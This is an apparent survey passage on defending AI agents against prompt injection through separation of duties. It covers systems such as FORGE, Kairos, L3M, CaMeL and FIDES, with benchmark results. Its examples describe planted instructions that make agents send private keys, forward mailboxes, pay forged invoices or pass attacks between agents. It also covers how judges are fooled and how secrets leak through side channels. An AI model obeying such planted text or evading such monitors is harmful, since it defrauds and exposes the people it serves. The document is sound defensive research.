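Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose something similar, with a signed token that expires and works only once. They compared three designs on 36 made-up attacks. An agent with direct access carried out all 36, a design that made some checks beforehand but issued no token accepted 20, and the token design accepted none. All three accepted the eight legitimate requests. Gong and colleagues say that rates of exactly zero or one are expected when a check is either compulsory or missing. The test shows that the program follows its rules, but it involved no live language model, so it doesn't show how often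 real agents would cause trouble.

### Rules that depend on history

A gate that checks each request in isolation can't enforce dynamic separation, because it has no record of who did the earlier steps. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that keeps this history. It records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with arrows from everything that may have influenced it. Nobody can tell which parts of its input a model really used, so FORGE treats each output as depending on everything the model was given. This may block some harmless actions, but that is safer than missing a real dependency.

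The rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One of them reads:

`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

This rule means "refuse action a if it calls a protected service and has no approval". Other rules define what counts as an approval, and they can trace an approval back through any number of steps. Datalog always reaches an answer, which matters when an action is waiting for one. In tests with 32 agents running at once, the typical check took less than a millisecond.

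One of the tests used a coding agent that could push changes to a shared repository. A rule blocked any push until every recent edit had passed a security scan run after that edit. In the demonstration, the agent added a search feature with a flaw that would let users tamper with the database. The feature passed its ordinary tests, but FORGE blocked the push and told the agent to run the scanner. The scanner found the flaw, and the agent fixed it and tried the push again. The scanner served as the second party here, so a flaw it can't detect would still get through.

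Another test used a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. In each session, an agent needed a supervisor's approval before it could read drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. When the rule wasn't enforced, the agents read labels without approval 40 times in 15 trials. When FORGE enforced it, they never did. They reached the right answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE. The average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it, mostly because a blocked agent had to get approval and try again. The rule guarantees that the supervisor's approval came first, but not that the supervisor considered the request.

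Enforcement can even improve results when following the rules is part of the job. With FORGE, the share of tasks that three models completed correctly on an airline customer service benchmark rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. In retail it rose only from 86.3 to 87.4 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE.

FORGE had greater drawbacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, where the agent was the older GPT-4o. When the user's request was repeated after each tool result, 14.1 percent of attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9 percent, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7 percent to 62.5 percent.

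Palumbo and colleagues state a formal guarantee that FORGE never allows an action its rules forbid. The guarantee holds only if FORGE observes every relevant action and records the history correctly. FORGE inserts its checks into the software that dispatches tool calls and into two common libraries for web requests, so a program that opens its own network connection can bypass them.

The rules can also be too loose. The airline policy requires the customer to confirm before the agent changes a booking, but a "yes" anywhere earlier in the conversation counts, even if it was about a different reservation. Although FORGE enforces this rule perfectly, the agent may still make a change the customer didn't ask for.

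### Holding an action until it becomes irreversible

The first step of an attack often looks like ordinary work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a software project. The guide tells it to install a small script that sends the user's private key to the attacker whenever somebody saves a version of the code. Many projects use harmless scripts that run at the same point, so a gate that refused them all would be a nuisance.

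Their system, Kairos, can release an action, refuse it or defer it. When it defers a file change, it applies the change to a copy that only the agent can see, and the agent carries on as if the change were real. Kairos can also hold a network request and give the agent a placeholder reply. In the example, when the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the key, and Kairos refuses. This attempt provides the evidence that was missing when the agent installed the script, so Kairos discards the script before it reaches the real project.

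Kairos has to decide on some actions before they happen. If the agent needs the contents of a web page to continue, Kairos must decide before it sends the request. Kairos could hold the $48,000 bank transfer while the agent updates the ledger, but it would also have to decide before the money left.

Kairos uses fixed rules to settle most cases. The rules release an action if the values that control it, such as the recipient or destination, come from a source the operator trusts and the data is allowed to go there. They can also refuse an action or defer it to a separate language model or a person, who sees the user's task and what has happened since. The model or person can't overturn a refusal. In the AgentDojo tests without attacks, the rules alone released 83 percent of actions.

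Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three sets of prompt injection attacks. In one of them, AgentDyn, the agent has to work out its plan as it goes, and in another, AutoDojo, the attacker keeps rewriting the injected text to get past the defense.

| Tests | Attacks that succeeded without a defense | Attacks that succeeded with Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed without a defense | Ordinary tasks completed with Kairos |
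|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

A strict version, also tested on AgentDojo, refused everything Kairos would have deferred. It stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks. Deferring doubled the amount of useful work with no measurable loss of security, which is the best argument for a third verdict. Deferring also used 17.7 percent more tokens, the units of text that models process, and 33.6 percent more when the agent was under attack.

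Holding actions works less well when later steps depend on them. On AgentDyn, an agent under attack finished 37.1 percent of its tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5 percent for an undefended agent.

Kairos comes closer than FORGE to the requirement that the monitor is always in use. It runs the agent inside a small virtual machine, and everything that leaves the machine has to pass through Kairos as a file operation or a network request, whether it came from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. But precise rules are harder to write for Kairos, because it receives a request to a web address where a gate on tool calls would receive "pay invoice 117".

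The attack tests didn't use this virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues connected the simulated tool calls to Kairos's rules through an adapter. The results are therefore evidence about the rules and the judge, but the argument that nothing can get around Kairos rests on the design of the virtual machine.

The judge can also be manipulated, because it has to read the suspicious text to rule on it. The attacks that still worked in AutoDojo targeted tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document. The judge mistook the attacker's instructions in the document for the user's.

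### Write, gate and execute in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that separates writing a program from running it, much as Clark and Wilson's rule E4 does. One party writes the code, a second approves it and a third runs it. The paper compares this to a protection in ordinary computers that stops a program from both writing to a piece of memory and running what is in it.

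The simplest case involves a Makefile, which lists the commands for building a program. An agent may edit the Makefile, but only a human can approve it. After approval, L3M stores a fingerprint of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. It runs the commands only if all of these are unchanged, so any edit cancels the approval. This avoids the swapped-file defect that Jing found.

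L3M's larger builds have three stages, which two agents can share:

| Stage | Agent | What it can see or change | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Builder | Reads public lists of the components it needs and downloads them | Yes |
| Build | Builder | Reads the private source code and produces a program | No |
| Run | Runner | Runs the finished program and writes only to a new output folder | No |

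An attacker who takes over the builder can produce a malicious program but can't run it, and one who takes over the runner can't change the program it received. Once a stage has read the private code, no later stage can use the network. The build is the weak point because building a program often means running some of its code, so the sandbox around that stage has to contain any damage on its own.

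L3M always requires a human to approve an ordinary Makefile, but it doesn't require anyone to split a build between two agents. L3M also lets an agent write small tools for itself and use them without approval, but it first checks each tool and rejects any that would need permissions the agent doesn't already have.

### What L3M proves and what it assumes

L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Eisenach and colleagues used Lean to prove properties of the code that makes the checks, and if a change to that code breaks one of the proofs, the code won't build. The table lists the main properties.

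| What is proved | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| An agent can't name a file path that leads out of its own folders | Links that point elsewhere, which L3M checks when the program runs |
| A new agent gets no more authority than the agent that created it | Permissions that a human adds later |
| No agent can grant itself permissions | An agent with unrestricted access to the machine, which can change the records directly |
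| Under the default settings, an action that L3M can neither undo nor limit in advance always goes to review | Whether the reviewer is right |
| L3M can restore a file to what it was before a recorded edit | Whether the storage system returns what it saved |

These proofs cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks add up to a secure system but haven't proved it. They also have to trust the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, several ordinary programs and the model provider. L3M therefore has a much larger trusted base than the reference monitor Anderson wanted, even though its proofs go further than most.

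The proofs also depend on sensible human choices. A person can approve a Makefile without reading it, or give one agent both the private code and unlimited network access, and L3M will enforce either choice exactly. An agent under an attacker's control can still do any damage its permissions allow.

### What review costs

L3M lets an agent read files, make changes that L3M can undo, and use the network addresses named in its permissions without review. For anything riskier, a second model with no tools reads the request and the agent's reason for it, then rules the request safe or unsafe. The agent can then go ahead with a safe request, choose another method, withdraw, or defend a request that the reviewer called unsafe. If the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a second round, L3M asks a human.

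Eisenach and colleagues measured the cost on 37 programming tasks, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 was the agent, and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed only its shell calls, the commands an agent sends to the operating system. These made up a quarter of the agent's tool calls.

Reviewing a call added about 2.6 model calls and typically 8.6 seconds. Over a whole attempt, the agent with review used roughly 85 percent more model calls and 50 percent more tokens. Review made no clear difference to the success rate. Without review, the agent solved 41.7 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. With review, it solved 40.5 percent when L3M automatically approved every remaining disagreement, and 43.2 percent when L3M rejected them all.

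Removing the shell eliminates the need for review, but the agent then solved only 27.0 percent of the tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 59.5 percent with all its permission checks switched off. The restrictions probably don't account for the whole gap, because L3M is also new and untuned.

Only 2.4 percent of the reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that a human would have to settle. That is few enough for a person to give each one some thought, which the clerk with 14 seconds per invoice could not do. The reviewer sent another 6 percent of calls to safer tools, and the agent withdrew 2 percent after an objection.

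The low number is reassuring only if the reviewer was right to let the rest through. Its first verdict was "safe" about two thirds of the time. When it wasn't, about nine in ten second rounds ended with "safe" after the agent defended its request. The agent may have supplied a good explanation that was missing at first, or it may have persuaded the reviewer without one. The tasks included no attacks, so the experiment measured the burden of review but not how many bad actions it would catch.

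## Separating what an agent reads from what it can do

Suppose the firm's payment agent can also look things up in the ledger and email suppliers. One invoice contains a planted request for the prices the firm pays the supplier's competitors. The agent looks up the prices and emails them to the supplier. A policy gate that checks each tool call separately will let both calls through, because the agent needs the ledger for its work and writes to suppliers every day.

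FORGE, the gate that keeps a history, can refuse such an email. Palumbo and colleagues give it a rule that blocks a message to an outsider only when the message may both contain secrets and have been influenced by untrusted text. But once the agent has read an invoice and the ledger, FORGE counts both as possible influences on everything the agent writes, so the rule blocks all its emails to suppliers. To allow those emails again, the firm has to ensure that no single model both reads the invoice and can act.

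Offices rarely need to separate reading from acting. The clerk who opens the mail can usually answer it too, because a letter may mislead her but won't take control of her in the way that a planted instruction can take control of a model.

Training models to ignore planted instructions, or filtering those instructions out, would be simpler than separating what an agent reads from what it can do, but these defenses have not proved reliable. Willison's newsletter *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes how researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and beat most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in most of the original evaluations.

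### Two models and a controller

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries out the tool calls and passes material between the two models.

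Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model never sees the email's text. Text planted in the email can still corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model that reads it has no tools to misuse.

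Willison allowed one exception, in which the controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model if it can check that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories, since a word like "urgent" can't carry a new instruction. He still called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, makes the assistant worse to use, and fails if a programmer mistakenly lets raw text through to the privileged model. It also treats everything the user enters as trusted, so an attacker can still try to trick the user into pasting in harmful text.

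### CaMeL and one email

Using two models protects the choice of steps, but not the values used in them. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The assistant then sends the document there.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

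```
message = latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, text="We are meeting tomorrow.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and labels it as coming from an untrusted source.
2. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter labels the result as derived from the email.
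3. Before it sends the reminder, it checks the address and its label against a policy. If the user already trusts that address, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

If the email tells the assistant to forward the user's whole mailbox, nothing happens, because the program has no line that forwards mail. If the email gives a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may well return it. The format check won't catch this, because the attacker's address is also correctly formatted. Clark and Wilson's rule C5 has the same weakness with a well-formed false invoice. The label prevents the interpreter from treating the address as trusted.

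*CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, points out that CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call. It can therefore refuse a call after earlier steps have taken effect. If the program orders a machine and then tries to pay for it, the order may stand even though CaMeL blocks the payment.

### How labels spread, and where they leak

Microsoft researchers built a similar system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). FIDES labels every piece of data for integrity (whether its source is trustworthy) and confidentiality (who may see it). When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. The supplier's invoice is untrusted but not secret, and the ledger is trusted but secret, so an email based on both is untrusted and secret. A policy can then block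 the agent from sending that email outside the firm.

The model in FIDES picks one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, rather than writing the whole program in advance. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable if reading it would give the model's context a more restrictive label. If the model needs information about the hidden data, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The policy can restrict such an answer less than free text, because a fixed format leaves less room for an attack.

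It is easy to get the tracking wrong, though. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in CaMeL's. A program along these lines shows one of them:

```
small = True
rich = True
if balance > 100000: small = False
if small: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=outsider, text="rich")
```

Suppose the balance is a secret $250,000. The third line changes `small`, and CaMeL labels that variable as secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` remains true and public, and the email goes out. With a balance of $50,000, the fourth line would have set `rich` to false and the program would have sent nothing. The outsider learns which side of $100,000 the balance is on because CaMeL labels a variable only when the program changes it, and here an unchanged variable reveals the secret.

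The other leak comes from the code around the interpreter, which tries again when a policy blocks a program. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret. An attacker would still have to get the privileged model to write a suitable program, which is hard because that model doesn't read the attacker's text.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They proved that, in every program written in the language, if a label bars an observer from learning about some data, changing that data doesn't change the probabilities of what the observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that runs the agent. Programs can still relabel data, but only with an explicit command that an auditor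 can look for.

### What the separation achieves in tests

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. That is a small loss in exchange for guarantees that don't depend on recognizing attacks.

Later results vary more. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but that practical attacks still worked without them. FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1, than a basic agent under the same policies, which block much of what the basic agent tries to do. With the policies off, FIDES completed 6.3 percent fewer tasks than the basic agent.

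Policy checks can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, which always enforces its rules, completed about as many as CaMeL did with the checks off, and it resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. They tested only the banking tasks, so it isn't clear how well their agent would do on the others.

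### When one agent's data become another's orders

CaMeL protects one agent, but a firm may well have several, with one assigning work to the others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the protection survives this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* They built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with no policies configured. One read a database, one sent messages, and a coordinator instructed the other two. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the same information to an outside address.

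The coordinator's privileged model never received the planted text. But its program pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into a request to the messaging agent, after words like "send Julie this summary". The messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its own privileged model read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and the email.

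Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in any system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data, as long as the agents can include tool output in their instructions to each other. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and labeled data. The instruction can't contain anything that came from a tool, and the receiving agent's privileged model doesn't see the data.

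They also split AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and each setup. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
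| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past individual CaMeL used boundary laundering. The two strongest models hardly needed any defense in these tests, but the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero does not mean it is immune, citing a public competition in which attackers who could adapt had some success against every leading model tested.

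Performance dropped more on a second benchmark, which had 112 industrial maintenance tasks and no attacks. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 for those two models. If that trend continues, the separation will reduce success rates less as models improve, though five models are too few to be sure.

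### The Rule of Two

A developer can apply the same principle without labels or a special interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and says that an agent should have no more than two of them in one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

A person or some other reliable check has to approve the actions of an agent that needs all three. A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context, because planted text can influence the agent for as long as it stays in the context.

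In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack.

| Property removed | How the assistant works | Why the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | It never sees the spam |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment | It has nothing worth stealing |
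| Outside communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The stolen mail can't leave |

An agent can also change its properties partway through a session. It might search the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens the firm's internal systems.

In his newsletter, Willison at first liked Meta's rule a lot. His own earlier warning, the "lethal trifecta", covered only the theft of private data, while Meta's rule also covered agents that change things. He later objected, in a Hacker News thread on *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". An agent with no access to private data can still do harm. For example, if it reads customer reviews and updates the firm's public website, a planted review could make it post a link to a scam. Meta's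 team accepted the criticism and changed the diagram. Meta also says that following the rule isn't enough by itself, since agents make mistakes without any attacker and users approve warnings blindly.

Unlike CaMeL's policies, the rule is easy to remember and to check in a design review. But it applies only to the properties of one agent in one session. A firm could split the three properties between two agents that exchange ordinary text, and get boundary laundering even though each agent satisfies the rule.

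### A limit on what can leave

If two agents have to communicate, the firm can at least limit how much passes between them. Eisenach and colleagues, who built L3M, work out such a limit for a research project with private source code. One agent can read the code but has no network access, while a second, the researcher, can search the web but has no access to the project. The first agent sends a question, such as a request for recent work on some method, and the researcher sends back what it finds.

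Let S be the source code, M everything the private agent sends, E everything the researcher sends to the outside world, and Z the information that is already public. If M has a fixed length of k bytes, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

The term on the left is the information E gives about the source code to someone who already knows Z. The first inequality holds because the researcher knows nothing private except what M contains, and processing can't add information about the code. The next holds because a message can't reveal more than its information content, H. Finally, k bytes can carry at most 8k bits of information.

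A 100-byte message can therefore leak at most 800 bits, even if the researcher then visits a million web pages. That is tiny compared with a large program, but enough to hold three typical 256-bit encryption keys. The limit protects most of the source code much better than it protects a password.

The calculation also assumes that M includes everything the researcher can observe. If messages vary in length, the length carries information, so the private agent has to pad them to a fixed size. An agent that can choose which minute of the hour to write in can signal almost six more bits. The firm must also count the number of messages, any shared files and every other side channel toward M, or rule them out. L3M's permissions separate the two agents' files and network access, but this doesn't prove that no side channel exists, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on the total.

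Eisenach and colleagues have designed, but not built, a system that would count secret bytes both when an agent reads them and when it sends anything out. An agent that has read 64 secret bytes and sends two 50-byte requests can have leaked at most 64 secret bytes, because it can't leak what it never read. Having the agent choose from a menu reduces the possible leak further. If the researcher offers 256 possible questions and the private agent only picks one, its choice reveals at most eight bits.

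### A limit on what can get in

Separation of duties can also protect against planted instructions. Eisenach and colleagues describe an agent that sorts bug reports without reading them, since anyone can write one. A small program starts a fresh agent with no files or network access, gives it one report, and asks whether the report describes a particular kind of fault. The program passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" back to the sorting agent, and treats any other reply, a failure or a timeout as "unclear".

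This is the exception that Willison allowed in 2023. A choice among three answers carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, so a report can influence the sorting agent by at most that much in one call. Over 100 calls, the limit rises to about 158 bits. This assumes that the sorting agent learns nothing from how long a call takes or how it fails, and the limit no longer applies if the agent opens the report itself.

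The number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of the damage it can do if it is wrong. Suppose the firm's quarantined reader looks at the $48,000 invoice and answers whether the firm should pay it. A sentence planted in the invoice can make it answer "yes", which releases the money. The firm would do better to have the reader copy out the invoice number and let the policy gate decide whether to pay. A question with three possible answers is suitable where a mistake does little harm, such as choosing which clerk should look at a letter.

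### Plans made before reading

Some tasks don't fit this separation because the agent can't know which tools it needs until it reads the data. If a user asks an agent to do everything due today on a to-do list, for example, the agent has to read the list first. Costa and colleagues distinguish such tasks from data-independent ones, which one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve whatever the data turn out to be.

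CaMeL can handle some of these tasks because its program can contain branches, such as paying an invoice now if it is overdue and next week if it isn't. The invoice then influences which branch runs but can't add a new one. However, the privileged model has to foresee every branch. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL failed because it had committed to a plan before seeing the data. CaMeL can only follow its program, so it can't respond to an unexpected problem by calling another tool, as an ordinary agent can.

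The program also has to process each tool's output before the privileged model has seen an example of it. Developers therefore have to document the exact format of each tool's output once, whereas ordinary agents can work out the format as they go.

The additional model calls make every task slower. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or add warnings to it. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that relies on ordinary users to do this. If the policies are too strict, CaMeL requests approval so often that users get into the habit of clicking yes.

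Even when the separation works, the answers can be wrong. The quarantined model can misread a legitimate email, or a planted sentence can make it write a false summary that the user may believe. Peters-Gill and colleagues also saw agents return similar data, such as figures for a different period, when they couldn't find what they had been asked for. The coordinator's program, written before the reply arrived, sometimes carried on as if the data were right. If the firm asks for March's deliveries and gets April's, CaMeL won't catch the error, because its labels record where the figures came from and not which month they describe.

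## Making agents count as separate parties

Dividing a task between agents helps only if the agents are separate parties, and a computer can't check that directly. A payment program, for example, can only compare account names. This comparison already fails when one employee has two accounts or five people share a login. Such cases are exceptions among people, and an auditor can look for them, but they are common among agents because anyone can create an agent in minutes and the quickest way to give it access is to hand over someone's existing password.

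### Three ways to pass the same check

Suppose the payment program releases money only if one account entered the invoice and a different account approved it. A forged invoice for $48,000 arrives.

In the first case, the firm has a single AI assistant, and the bookkeeper and the manager have both given it their passwords so it can clear their queues. It enters the invoice as the bookkeeper and approves it as the manager. The program finds two names and pays the invoice, although neither employee has looked at it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes giving agents personal and work passwords as common, and warns that nobody can then establish who did what. Some tools also let an agent ask its user for more information during a task, so it may get a password that way.

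In the second case, the firm has one agent to enter invoices, one to approve them and one to pay them, and all three share one API key (a long password for programs). At first the program refuses every invoice because the same account entered and approved it. The refusal is correct, but it stops all the firm's payments, so an administrator exempts the account from the rule. An instruction planted in the forged invoice can now make the agent that enters invoices approve and pay it too. The payment passes the bank's check, which tests only whether the key may release payments. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove identity and that anyone who obtains it can use it.

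In the third case, each agent has its own account and narrow permissions, but the bookkeeper set up both the agent that enters invoices and the agent that approves them. She has told the approving agent that bills from a certain supplier are always in order. The program pays those bills because the agents that entered and approved them have different names.

| Arrangement | What the record shows | Check that passes wrongly | What the program should compare |
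|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with two employees' passwords | The bookkeeper entered, the manager approved | The two accounts differ | The agent behind each login |
| Three agents with one key | One account did everything | The key may release payments | A separate credential for each agent |
| One employee owns both agents | One agent entered, another approved | The two accounts differ | The owners of the agents |

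Jing quotes an industry analysis that makes the same point as the third case, that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other", while people can't approve theirs.

Giving an agent its own account can even weaken the check. While the bookkeeper's agent uses her account, the program at least stops her from approving what the agent entered. Once the agent has its own account, she can approve its work. The firm therefore also needs to count an agent as its owner whenever it compares parties.

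The owner in the firm's register may not be the only person who controls the agent. If one administrator can rewrite both agents' instructions, the agents have a common owner in practice. In many firms, somebody in the IT department will have that power.

### The confused deputy

An outsider can also get a payment through an agent without owning the agent or knowing any password. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the systems designer Norm Hardy used a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, to describe the general problem.

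Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics in a file there, so the company let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no right to change that file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so it allowed the write, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

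The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it couldn't specify which one it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare first added rules about which files a program could open, but new permissions created holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke legitimate programs. At one point the test for opening a file needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". The company then let programs switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

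Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify an object and permit its use. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would have to supply a ticket for the file receiving it, so a user without a ticket for the billing file could not send output there.

A payment agent can easily become a confused deputy. Suppose a salesman who has no payment rights asks the agent to pay his friend's $48,000 invoice. The agent has its own permission to pay, so the payment program's permission check passes. An auditor who looks up the salesman will see that he has no permission to release payments. If the agent had to use the salesman's permissions for his request, the program would refuse the payment.

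Capabilities solve less of the problem for an AI agent than for a compiler. Fixed code determined which ticket the compiler used for each output. A language model that holds tickets from both the firm and the salesman may choose the wrong one after reading a persuasive message. Software outside the model therefore has to attach the right authority to each request, based on where the request came from.

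### Delegation that can only narrow

When one party starts an agent, it can give the agent some of its permissions. Under narrowing delegation, which engineers call attenuation, the agent can never receive more than that. If P(x) is the set of permissions that x holds, and x starts y, then

P(y) ⊆ P(x).

For example, the bookkeeper is allowed to enter any invoice. She lets her agent enter invoices from one supplier, and that agent starts another that can only read the supplier's orders. No agent in the chain can do anything the bookkeeper couldn't, however long the chain becomes. L3M enforces this limit on new agents, and NIST mentions draft standards that would extend it to chains of people and agents on different systems.

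Narrowing also preserves static separation, in which nobody holds every permission for a task. All the agents below the bookkeeper hold subsets of her permissions, so even together they can't approve an invoice if she can't.

This breaks down when employees hold overlapping permissions and the firm relies on dynamic separation, which bars a person from a step only if she did another step on the same invoice. Suppose two managers may each enter and approve invoices, but not their own. One of them starts an agent that can only enter and another that can only approve:

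- manager: {enter, approve}
- first agent: {enter}
- second agent: {approve}

Both delegations obey the rule, and both agents have less power than the manager. The first agent enters the $48,000 invoice, the second approves it, and the program finds two different names. But the manager has both entered and approved the invoice through the agents, which the firm meant to prevent.

An agent that works for two people causes a different failure. The bookkeeper gives the shared assistant {enter} and the manager gives it {approve}. Neither has delegated more than she holds, but the assistant now has both permissions. The firm can stop it from combining them by limiting each request to

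P(agent) ∩ P(person who made the request).

The bookkeeper's requests can then never lead to an approval. But the assistant could still enter the invoice for the bookkeeper and later approve it for the manager, who may have told it to clear her queue without reading anything in it herself. To prevent this, the firm has to record both the agent and the person it is acting for at every step, and refuse the payment if either appears in two steps that should be separate.

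### Separate identities in Microsoft's and Amazon's guidance

Microsoft's guidance of July 2026 advises companies to give every agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose, instead of a shared secret or a reused service account. The identity should last as long as the agent does, but any extra permissions should expire when a particular job ends. Other systems should recheck the agent's permissions at each call, because otherwise the whole process is only as secure as the system with the weakest checks.

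Microsoft warns that agents' permissions tend to grow. For example, a team gives an agent read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the fixes require. Access to email, files or a code repository may look harmless on its own, but the combination allows actions that nobody authorized as a whole. Microsoft therefore recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for making changes, with an extra approval before the agent deletes or exports anything. The extra approval matters most for separation of duties, because an agent that switches between two roles is still one party.

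In AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, each type of agent gets its own role, tagged as an agent, and an organization-wide rule prevents anything with that tag from taking on a role meant for human operators. An agent working for a user carries a token, a signed digital pass, that identifies both. In one of AWS's designs, the field `sub` identifies the agent and `onBehalfOf` identifies the user. The agent never receives the user's password.

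Such a token contains most of what the payment program needs. If the entry shows "invoice-agent, on behalf of the bookkeeper" and the approval shows "approval-agent, on behalf of the bookkeeper", the program can refuse the payment. But the firm has to write that rule itself, because AWS's guidance covers telling agents and people apart but not comparing the people behind two agents. An agent that runs on its own, such as one that starts every night, has no user in its token, so the program would have to look up the named owner that Microsoft recommends.

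### Who may approve Copilot's work

GitHub, a widely used service for storing and reviewing code, has had to decide when a person counts as separate from an agent. Developers propose changes as pull requests, and the code's owners can require other people to approve a pull request before anyone merges it. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, also opens pull requests. Copilot is the author of these, so a check that only compared the author's name with the approver's would let the developer who assigned the task approve the result.

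GitHub closes this gap by requiring approval from someone other than the person who asked for the pull request, though its documentation describes the rule in two ways. *Review output from Copilot* tells the developer that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward the required number". GitHub's page on the agent's risks says that the person who asked for the pull request can't approve it at all, which was also GitHub's wording during the agent's preview in 2025.

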